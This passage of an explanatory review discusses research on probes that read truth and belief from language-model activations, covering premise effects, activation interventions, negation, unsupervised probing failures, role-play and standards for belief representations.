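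E3 and E4 depended on the kind of item. On the science items, the probes trained with premises had an E3 close to zero, as expected of conditional beliefs. On the picture items, these probes fell between conditional and marginal. For instance, the most accurate logistic regression probe gave supported hypotheses 0.93 after an affirmed premise and still 0.77 after a denied one.

That isn't necessarily a mistake. As with the children playing in water, the denied description may be wrong only in a detail. When the denied premise says that fog isn't made of water droplets, less of its support for the hypothesis remains. But a model that associated "water" with "wet" and gave too little weight to "incorrect" would produce the same numbers.

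### Larger models and instruction tuning

The larger Llama 2 model was more accurate in most conditions but not more consistent. On the science items, its probes trained without premises had an E1 between 1.48 and 1.80 at their most accurate layers, so gibberish affected them more than the real premise did. The corresponding range for the smaller model was 0.68 to 1.04. When training included premises, the larger model's E1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 over both chosen layers, again higher than the smaller model's. The models differed little on the picture items.

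A larger model probably knows more of the science answers in advance, so it may have learned less from the premises. That would reduce the premise effect and increase every score. It would also explain why the picture items, whose answers no model can know in advance, don't show the same increase. These scores therefore show no consistent gain from the model's larger size, but they don't establish that the larger model is more easily distracted.

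Schouten and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, using probes trained on science items without premises. In the later layers of the tuned version, E4 was higher relative to E3. Whether the text affirmed or denied the premise made more of a difference, as it would for a reader with conditional beliefs. They suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it more likely to represent earlier statements as true. This is plausible, since a model that constantly treated the user's statements as doubtful would be hard to instruct, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

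### A check with unseen pictures

Schouten and colleagues could use the picture items to check whether the probes had learned only the patterns of phrasing that Poliak and colleagues found in the hypotheses. A hypothesis is worded the same way with or without a premise before it, so a probe that had learned only those patterns shouldn't respond sensibly to premises.

The mass-mean and logistic regression probes responded to the premise. When the premise was affirmed, the mass-mean probe gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.61 and contradicted ones 0.38, and the logistic regression probe gave them 0.67 and 0.32. The probes were 88% and 85% accurate, respectively, so they must have picked up more than the phrasing.

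The probes did much worse with denied premises. Schouten and colleagues note that the denied premise had too large an effect on the logistic regression probe, as in the second worked case, and suspect that the pattern in the hypotheses was interfering. But the mass-mean probe had the same problem at its most accurate layer, averaging 0.65 after a denied supporting premise and 0.61 after an affirmed one. The check therefore shows that the probes respond to what a premise is about, but not that they properly take into account whether the text calls it correct. In the larger model, denied premises no longer had the bigger effect at the most accurate layers, although the two averages for logistic regression were still almost equal, at 0.66 and 0.68.

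Schouten and colleagues conclude that logistic regression failed to reveal the coherence that the other methods revealed. This conclusion fits the results on the picture items without premises, but not their results as a whole. When they trained the probes with premises, a logistic regression probe had the best overall error ranking on both datasets, for both sizes of Llama 2.

### Changing the premise inside the model

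The experiments so far show that the probe's output changes when the text does, but not that the model uses the truth direction to work out what follows from a premise. The direction might only reflect the result of a process that happens elsewhere.

To test this, Schouten and colleagues changed the model's activations without changing the text. They gave the larger Llama 2 model science items with affirmed premises. They shifted the activations of the premises along the truth direction, away from "true", in layers 8 to 14 at the word "correct" and the period after it. Each shift was as long as the distance between the average true and the average false activation. The model then processed the hypothesis, and they used the same direction to read the hypothesis's probability.

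Supported hypotheses became less likely and contradicted ones more likely. The largest effect was a drop of about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses. Directions from mass-mean probing and CCR had a larger effect than the direction from logistic regression.

The text was identical in each comparison, so the change inside the model must have caused the change in the probability. The opposite effects on the two kinds of hypothesis also rule out the possibility that the model merely copied the shift from the premise to the hypothesis, since that should have made both kinds less likely.

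However, the shift could have produced this result simply by making the premise harder for the model to use. A supported hypothesis starts with a high probability and a contradicted one with a low probability, so both would move towards the middle. Schouten and colleagues compared three truth directions with one another but do not report a shift of the same length in a random direction, which would have tested this explanation. They also ran the experiment in reverse, pushing denied premises towards "true". This version is potentially more informative because a real effect on truth should push the probabilities apart, while making the premise harder to use would again move them towards the middle. However, their written account of the results covers only the affirmed premises.

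The size of the effect suggests that the direction is at most part of the mechanism. At its most accurate layer, the mass-mean probe for this model gave supported hypotheses a score of 0.86 after an affirmed premise and 0.58 after a denied one, a difference of 0.28. Shifting the activations by the typical distance between true and false produced about a third of that difference. The rest may depend on other directions, other layers, or other words in the premise, which the intervention did not change.

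The experiment also measured the effect on another probe reading, not on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed whether a model labeled a translation "TRUE" or "FALSE", so a truth direction can affect output. The new experiment shows that moving one sentence along such a direction can change the probe reading for another sentence, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered the science question differently.

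### Irrelevant context in newer models

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how context affects truth directions in newer models. The studies described below each cover only part of the full design, which includes affirmed and denied versions of the same premise, scrambled and unrelated premises, and hypotheses that the premise supports or contradicts.

*How Context Shapes Truth* is the closest match for E1 and E2. It uses four instruction-tuned models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters. For each statement, it subtracts the activation for a false response from the activation for a true one, both with and without context, then measures the angle between the two resulting vectors and the change in length. The relevant contexts include fact-checks, film synopses and legal texts. The irrelevant ones include random characters, random words, Wikipedia passages and contexts that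 belong to other statements.

In the two larger models, relevant context usually turned the vector more than irrelevant context did, at least outside the legal texts. The difference was clearest when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training. In Llama 3.1, such context turned the vector 22 degrees more than random characters did and 13 degrees more than a context from another statement did. But for fact-checks about disputed borders, the difference between relevant context and random characters was only about 3 degrees. In the two smaller models, relevant context seldom turned the vector more than irrelevant context did, but it generally lengthened the vector more.

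These measurements can't replace E1 and E2 because a larger angle means only that context changed how the model separates true from false, not that its judgments improved. *How Context Shapes Truth* warns that larger changes do not imply that the model uses the context well, and it found no consistent link between these changes and the probabilities the model gave to the words "True" and "False".

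Bao and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model five answered questions before the one they wanted it to judge. They measured how well probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and found almost no difference between when all five answers were correct and when three were wrong. This looks like much better resistance to irrelevant context, but a ranking can miss changes that E2 would count. If the wrong examples had lowered every probability by 0.2, for instance, the ranking would have stayed the same.

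In the most recent of these studies, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested the widest range of models, 12 in all, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They put pairs of statements into the form "Given x, P" and trained a probe to classify the result as true, false or neither. They call a belief *stable* to the extent that the probability of P stays above a threshold when x varies over all the statements the model doesn't reject.

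For statements about the locations of cities, the typical model's average stability was 0.88, so about one in eight of these statements was enough to bring a belief below the threshold. The average was 0.71 for medical facts and 0.74 for word definitions. Dies and colleagues interpret low stability as a sign that a belief is fragile, as when a model believes Oslo is in Norway but hasn't ruled out Sweden. But a statement about Oslo gives no reason to doubt one about Paris, so to the extent that x and P are unrelated, low stability is the kind of error that E2 measures.

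The instability was related to the models' answers, so it isn't just noise in the probes. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs with similar probabilities and repeatedly challenged the models about them in conversation. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs changed more on average. This is some evidence that when an extra sentence changes a probe's output, the model's judgment may be easy to change too.

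### Do newer models take the context as true?

Dies and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities for x, P and "Given x, P" were consistent with one another. Exact consistency was uncommon, but the typical adjustment needed to achieve it was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

This is weaker evidence for coherent conditional beliefs than it first appears, because the rules that Dies and colleagues use for "given" differ from those of ordinary probability. If x is false, "Given x, P" counts as neither true nor false, so it can never be more likely to be true than P is on its own. A premise can leave a belief intact or weaken it, but it can't support it, so the test has no equivalent of a positive premise effect. They also trained the probe with labels that follow these rules, which may account for some of the consistency.

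A conversation can have a much larger effect than a single premise. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the separation reversed for new questions, with the incorrect answers on the "factual" side.

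The researchers suspected that the direction had captured which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, so they trained a new probe on normal and opposite-day questions together to find a direction that worked for both. They then inserted a pre-written conversation in which the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. The new direction also reversed for questions about chakras, but it stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers followed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

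This selective change resembles conditional belief, since the model's activations changed as if the conversation's claims were true, while those for unrelated facts stayed the same. But science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, and one about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the direction. A reader who accepted everything in the text would have changed her judgments after the story too. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker.

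They also found that pushing activations along a direction could have opposite effects on the model's behavior at different points in a conversation. Schouten and colleagues tested their intervention on short prompts, so its effect might not carry over to long ones.

Role-play doesn't always change the probe's output this much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model play historical figures such as Darwin. When a prompt described the character, the model adopted his identity in every test answer, but the prompts had little effect on a truth probe's scores for false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

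For all 15 historical characters, the prompts lowered scores less for false statements that the character would have accepted than for false statements on similar topics that he would have rejected. So the context affected the probe's output in the expected direction, but not by enough to make the character's mistakes look true.

The two studies used different models and set up the role differently, and either difference could explain why the direction reversed in only one of them. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own "yes" or "no", while Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the statement in the model's reply, so position alone probably isn't the reason.

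Schouten and colleagues' items do not specify who affirms or denies the premise. An experimenter could attribute the same premise to the user, to a character in a story, or to the model in an earlier reply, and calculate E3 and E4 for each. If Lampinen and colleagues are right about role-play, the model should treat the premise most like an established fact when the model appears to have stated it.

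## Do the probes detect truth or something that goes with it?

When a child feeds Kermit the cookie, the experimenter needs the linking assumption to conclude that the child judged his sentence true. A researcher who gets 0.95 from a probe needs a similar assumption, that the probe responds to truth rather than to something correlated with truth in the training sentences. Schouten and colleagues' error scores can't show which of these the probe responds to, because a probe for another property, such as whether the writer of the text would accept the sentence, might respond to premises in much the same way.

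This is a known problem in image recognition. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can label them all correctly using only the ground, and may then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

### True, well known and easy to check

Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that truth probes are especially prone to this mistake. To train a probe with labels, researchers need sentences whose truth value they are sure of, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and any claim about how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment. The true sentences that remain are nearly all commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would get the same labels right as a probe for truth, and testing more sentences of the same kind wouldn't reveal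 the difference.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested one such property, the absence of "not". In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks to recognize true statements about five topics, and the networks did well on a sixth topic. But Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained few negations. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

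| Test sentences | Training sentences | Accuracy in three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics, affirmative | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, affirmative | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, affirmative, plus negated sentences about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics, affirmative | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences about companies | Other topics, affirmative | 43–56% |
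| Negated sentences about companies | All topics, affirmative, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" would classify a negated sentence correctly only when it misclassified the affirmative one. For the scientific facts, its accuracy on negated sentences would be a little under 20%. These probes were right about twice as often, so they neither ignored "not" nor handled it properly. Training on other negated sentences improved their accuracy only a little.

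Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that goes with truth in affirmative sentences. But they examined only the last nine layers of one model from 2023. Bao and colleagues later found that probes worked better on negation in more capable models, and Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters. The failure of these probes therefore doesn't show that language models have no truth direction.

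### Any consistent feature will do

Methods without labels don't need uncontroversial sentences, but they may pick out a property other than truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction along which a statement and its denial get probabilities that add up to 1. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. Checking more laws of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth, but many would remain.

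They also tried CCS on pairs like "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the scoring method made 50% the lowest possible result. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to recognize negation. Their average output was 0.97 or higher for affirmative sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones, whether the sentences were true or not. Subtracting separate averages, as Burns and colleagues did, was supposed to prevent this, but these probes were small neural networks, which can pick up differences that remain after the subtraction.

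Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned the objection into a theorem. Take any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe returns h when the question is followed by "Yes" and 1 − h when it is followed by "No". The two parts of the CCS formula are then

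[1 − h − (1 − h)]² = 0 and min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.

This is the best possible result, and it has nothing to do with the right answer. But the theorem shows only that such a probe exists. A simple probe might be unable to match it, or training might not reach it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments on three models with up to 70 billion parameters, starting each method from 50 random seeds.

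In one experiment, the largest model read film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, CCS and two other label-free methods no longer did better than chance at identifying the sentiment. The other two methods separated the texts by the added word instead, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its starting points.

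Researchers would remove "Banana" from a real dataset, but ordinary text often contains people's opinions. In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment.

The activations still contained the sentiment. They were grouped by Alice's opinion and, within those groups, by the review's sentiment. The label-free methods had picked up Alice's opinion because it was the more prominent feature. Logistic regression, which uses labels, worked well in all the experiments. A version of one model with extra training to follow instructions was less affected by Alice's opinion, which had to be repeated several times to produce an equally clear result.

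In a third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. According to the prompt, she always gives a wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she doesn't like capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

Schouten and colleagues' contrast-consistent reflection can have the same problem, because its formula doesn't specify which feature should differ between the two members of a pair. When it reached 94% accuracy on the science items, truth was presumably the prominent feature, but the researchers needed labels to find that out.

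### Whose belief?

Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that these probes found what Alice believes, because a probe that checked only whether the text ended with the word Alice had used, "positive" or "negative", would give the same results.

They do expect language models to represent other people's beliefs, since someone's politics or superstitions help predict what they will write next. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) provides some evidence for this. It found representations of characters' beliefs in 12 language models, although these representations changed easily with the wording of the prompt.

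In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the cup. Steele and colleagues found that one mechanism holds the color and a separate one selects whether the answer should be about Anna's belief or reality.

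The part that holds the color seems to work the same way for Anna's belief and for reality. When Steele and colleagues transferred the part for Anna's belief into the processing of a question about reality, or the reverse, the answer moved 87 to 95% of the way to the transferred value in three models, compared with a baseline of 3%. A probe that read only this part couldn't distinguish "blue" as a fact from "blue" as Anna's mistake. But this part holds a color rather than a truth value, so the result doesn't show that truth directions have the same limitation.

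### When "not" reverses the answer

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a more specific explanation for the trouble with negation in *Truth is universal* (2024). They found two directions that separate true sentences from false ones. Along one, the general direction, true sentences lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, which depends on *polarity* (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), the sides are reversed for negated sentences.

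A made-up example shows how this can mislead a probe. Each activation has two numbers, the first for the general direction and the second for the polarity direction. A mass-mean probe trained only on the two affirmative sentences has the direction (1, 2).

| Sentence | Truth value | Activation | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston is in the United States | True | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Boston is in Australia | False | (−1, −2) | −5 |
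| Boston is not in Australia | True | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Boston is not in the United States | False | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated ones wrong. If the strengths of the two directions were swapped, making the first activation (2, 1), a probe trained the same way would get all four right. If the strengths were equal, it would score both negated sentences zero. Training on all four sentences avoids the problem because the second number cancels out of the averages.

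Poulis and colleagues measured how the strengths of the two directions change from layer to layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction was stronger. This fits the reversed answers that Poulis and colleagues got from early layers. They conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

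A classifier can still tell true statements from false ones at the stage where the two directions are equally strong, if it uses both. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that did this with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

In the example, the second number is positive whenever the sentence *without* "not" is true. A probe that only detected "not" would give "Boston is in the United States" and "Boston is in Australia" the same score, so the polarity direction doesn't seem to be just a surface feature, as Poulis and colleagues describe it. The early layers seem to register whether the city and the country belong together, and the later ones seem to take "not" into account.

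The younger children in the Toronto study also reversed their answers to negative sentences, but the two reversals may have different causes. The children understood "not" and may have been using "no" to agree, whereas the model's reversal appears in an early layer and later goes away. A researcher who read only an early layer could wrongly conclude that the model couldn't handle negation, just as an experimenter who had only the yes/no answers could wrongly conclude this about the children.

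### Asking the model to judge

Most truth probes read activations from a statement without any request to evaluate it. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The directions from the two kinds of prompt had little in common, but the directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another.

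Asking the model whether a statement is true also changed how well probes carried over to new subjects. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested them on statements about cities. The probes carried over to a limited extent without the question, but with it they separated true from false almost perfectly for simple statements, their negations and pairs of statements joined by "and". This suggests that asking for a judgment can make a model's activations represent different kinds of truth more similarly. The effect varied between model families and didn't extend to statements that require counting.

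One explanation is that the question makes the model evaluate the statement. Another is that the probe detects the "yes" or "no" the model is about to produce. Poulis and colleagues tested two control prompts to check that the extra words weren't responsible for their results, but researchers need to consider the second explanation for any reading taken just before an answer. It is less of a concern for Schouten and colleagues' readings because they come after "correct" or "incorrect", when the text already contains the verdict.

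Probe results also depend on how difficult the statement is. Truth directions for simple facts appear in the early and middle layers, while those for arithmetic appear much later. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three, where guessing would score 0.5. For statements about how many of the listed cities are in a country, performance dropped when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model may be able to check each one separately without counting.

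Other researchers have found different limits. According to Poulis and colleagues, Haller and colleagues showed in 2025 that truth probes become less reliable when the input statements are corrupted. Ying and colleagues proposed in 2026 that models encode truth at several levels of generality, and that a direction may not carry over between empirical, logical and fictional truths. Researchers have also studied whether a model's activations reveal that its *own answer* is correct, which is a different question from whether a statement in the prompt is true.

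Models can also answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models on 18 ways for a user to express a belief. When the belief was false, the models often judged whether it was true instead of reporting what the user believed. Telling them not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 88%. Like the Toronto children's "no", the wrong answers came largely from misunderstanding the task.

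### Sentences that are neither true nor false

A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones has no category for a sentence that is neither. Suppose a researcher invents a town called Marvick and writes "Marvick is in Germany." The sentence isn't true, but if the name never appeared in the model's training data, the model has no basis for classifying it as false either. If the researcher instead trains a probe to separate "true" from "not true", she has to decide whether such sentences count as "not true", and her decision can shift the boundary the probe learns. If relabeling the sentences about invented towns also changes how the probe classifies sentences about real ones, those classifications depend on the researcher's definition of "not true" as well as on the model's activations.

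Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore argued in *The trilemma of truth in large language models* (2025) that probes should have more than two classes. They also used the activations of every token in a statement, not just the last one. Dies and colleagues, whose probe has the three classes true, false and neither, add that we can learn something from a belief's relations with other beliefs that we can't learn from its accuracy.

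A third class would be useful in a truth-value judgment task too. When a denied premise leaves open whether the children in a picture are wet, a two-way probe may return 0.5. It may also return 0.5 if the model has evidence on both sides, or if the probe has found nothing. Children had the same difficulty with a forced choice until Katsos and Bishop gave them a middle option, the middle-sized of three strawberries.

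### Four standards for a belief

No single test rules out all of these rival explanations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose four standards that a representation should meet before we treat it as something like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
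|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on subjects the model should know about | "Paris is in France" comes out as true |
| Coherence | The readings are roughly consistent, including for reworded and combined sentences | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | A probe that works on cities also works on numbers |
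| Use | The model uses the representation to work out what to write | Changing the reading for a fact changes the advice that depends on it |

The standard of accuracy has the same purpose as Davidson's principle of charity, and both apply to obvious matters first. The standard makes it hard to recognize a model with systematically false beliefs, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for such beliefs only after a method has been shown to work on true ones.

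A probe can meet that standard without revealing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they aren't the beliefs of his uncle, who buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Likewise, a probe may extract information about truth that the model never uses.

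The probe's probabilities also needn't match the model's degrees of belief. In CCS, the paired outputs 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but have a confidence penalty of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce the penalty to 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model's degree of belief is close to 0.5.

Coherence alone isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many other features are coherent too. Requiring perfect coherence would still be too strict, since people don't achieve it either. Dies and colleagues treat the departures from coherence they found as worth studying, not as a reason to abandon the framework.

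Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we would have no practical way to read them on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein thought the evidence was weakly against uniformity, partly because Marks and Tegmark had found different directions for affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues' results are more encouraging for simple facts in the middle layers and less so for arithmetic and counting.

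The standard of use is the hardest to test. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined tests, a model learns that it is raining and has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher shifts the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. But a researcher usually doesn't know how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its output. "Better" behavior also isn't always easy to define, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker.

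Schouten and colleagues changed a premise inside the model but measured only another probe reading. Their experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses what the probe detects than the umbrella test would be.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to language models. They trained simple probes on the activations and on single *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence that they meet the standard of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

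This supports talk of beliefs better than accuracy on a list of facts does. But the uniformity result depends on varied training data, which helps a probe find a direction that works for everything it was trained on. A stricter test is whether the direction also works on a kind of statement left out of the training data. Meeting the four standards on settled facts also doesn't show that the same direction responds correctly when a premise changes.

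### Is "judgment" the right word?

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks we should describe AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system. It would take facts about an AI system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, and list the AI system's attitudes over time. Ideally, it would also record the mechanism behind each attitude.

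A truth probe is at most a small piece of such a system, because it covers only one attitude, and only for the sentences that a researcher feeds to the model. A full system would also have to identify which propositions the model is dealing with. Chalmers calls the program highly nontrivial, and notes that for people we have only a piecemeal version, based largely on their behavior.

Others deny that a language model makes judgments at all. Levinstein and Herrmann quote Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. In his view, it may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but people who say Wikipedia *knows* where Burundi is don't mean it literally. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world or intention to communicate.

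Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses. An investor may care only about making money, but she still needs beliefs about companies to do it. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text. Their argument shows that a model could have beliefs, but they say that whether it does is largely an empirical question. They also leave open Bender and Shanahan's other worry, that nothing inside a language model amounts to a model of the world.

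A more moderate objection, from Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), is that researchers need behavioral evidence whether they look for attitudes or for mechanisms. Herrmann and Levinstein turn to activations because a language model's behavior is a limited guide to its beliefs, since it consists of text and nobody can offer the model money to bet on what it believes. But they were writing in 2024 about models that they said did no long-term planning. Today's models carry out long tasks with tools, so researchers have more behavior to compare with the probe readings. The two approaches also overlap, since the standard of use already requires an effect on behavior.

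Davidson's problem of two unknowns raises the deeper objection that there may be no single correct list of attitudes for a thought log to record. If an interpreter can adjust the meanings assigned to a speaker's words to fit the beliefs assigned to her, and the reverse, several combinations may fit the evidence equally well. Access to activations adds evidence that Davidson's interpreter didn't have, but someone still has to decide which activations count as a belief and what the belief is about. Herrmann and Levinstein offer one set of standards for deciding this, which they justify partly by how useful the resulting description would be to us.

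The choice of word matters less for a truth-value judgment task than for a thought log. A researcher can say that the activations separate sentences that fit the premises from sentences that don't, and test how far this holds, without deciding whether the model believes anything. She needs to claim that the model has beliefs only if she wants to say that it answered against its own judgment, as in lie detection.

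### What could correspondence mean for a model trained on text?

A model trained only on text can compare a sentence only with other text, so it isn't obvious why its activations would separate true sentences from false ones.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes that models learn to separate true statements from false ones because this helps them predict text. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. A writer who claims that the moon landing was faked, for example, is more likely than most to make another false claim, so a model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict what follows. A small model trained on artificial data with this property quickly memorized individual facts, and only much later came to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. Experiments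 with ordinary pretrained models supported the same pattern.

On this account, the model learns to distinguish true statements from false ones by which statements tend to appear together, and that sounds more like coherence than correspondence. But the pattern in the text is partly caused by facts about the world. Reliable writers agree about where Boston is because they, or their sources, have maps or have been there. The model's truth direction could thus depend on the world indirectly, as does the knowledge of someone who has only read about Boston. This indirect link is weak where many otherwise reliable writers share a mistake, since the mistake would appear alongside the same statements as a truth would.

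Schouten and colleagues' picture items are about undisclosed pictures, so no textbook covers whether the children in one are wet, and people don't commonly believe that they are. When a probe's score for "The children are wet" rises after a premise about water, several properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, including being widely believed and being easy to check online, can't explain the rise.

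Levinstein and Herrmann suggest another test with the same advantage. The prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and says that someone draws one at random. The probe should give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4. The test would also show whether the probe's outputs behave like degrees of belief, which a list of plainly true and false sentences can't show.

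Neither test separates correspondence from coherence, because the model gets only a description of the situation, so a sentence that matches the described situation also fits the preceding text. To separate them, a researcher would need a model that accepts pictures, and could show it children playing on dry grass with a caption that says they are playing in water. The model would be relying on the caption if the score for "The children are wet" rose, and on the picture if the score stayed low, much as a child might go by the toys when the narrator gets the story wrong.
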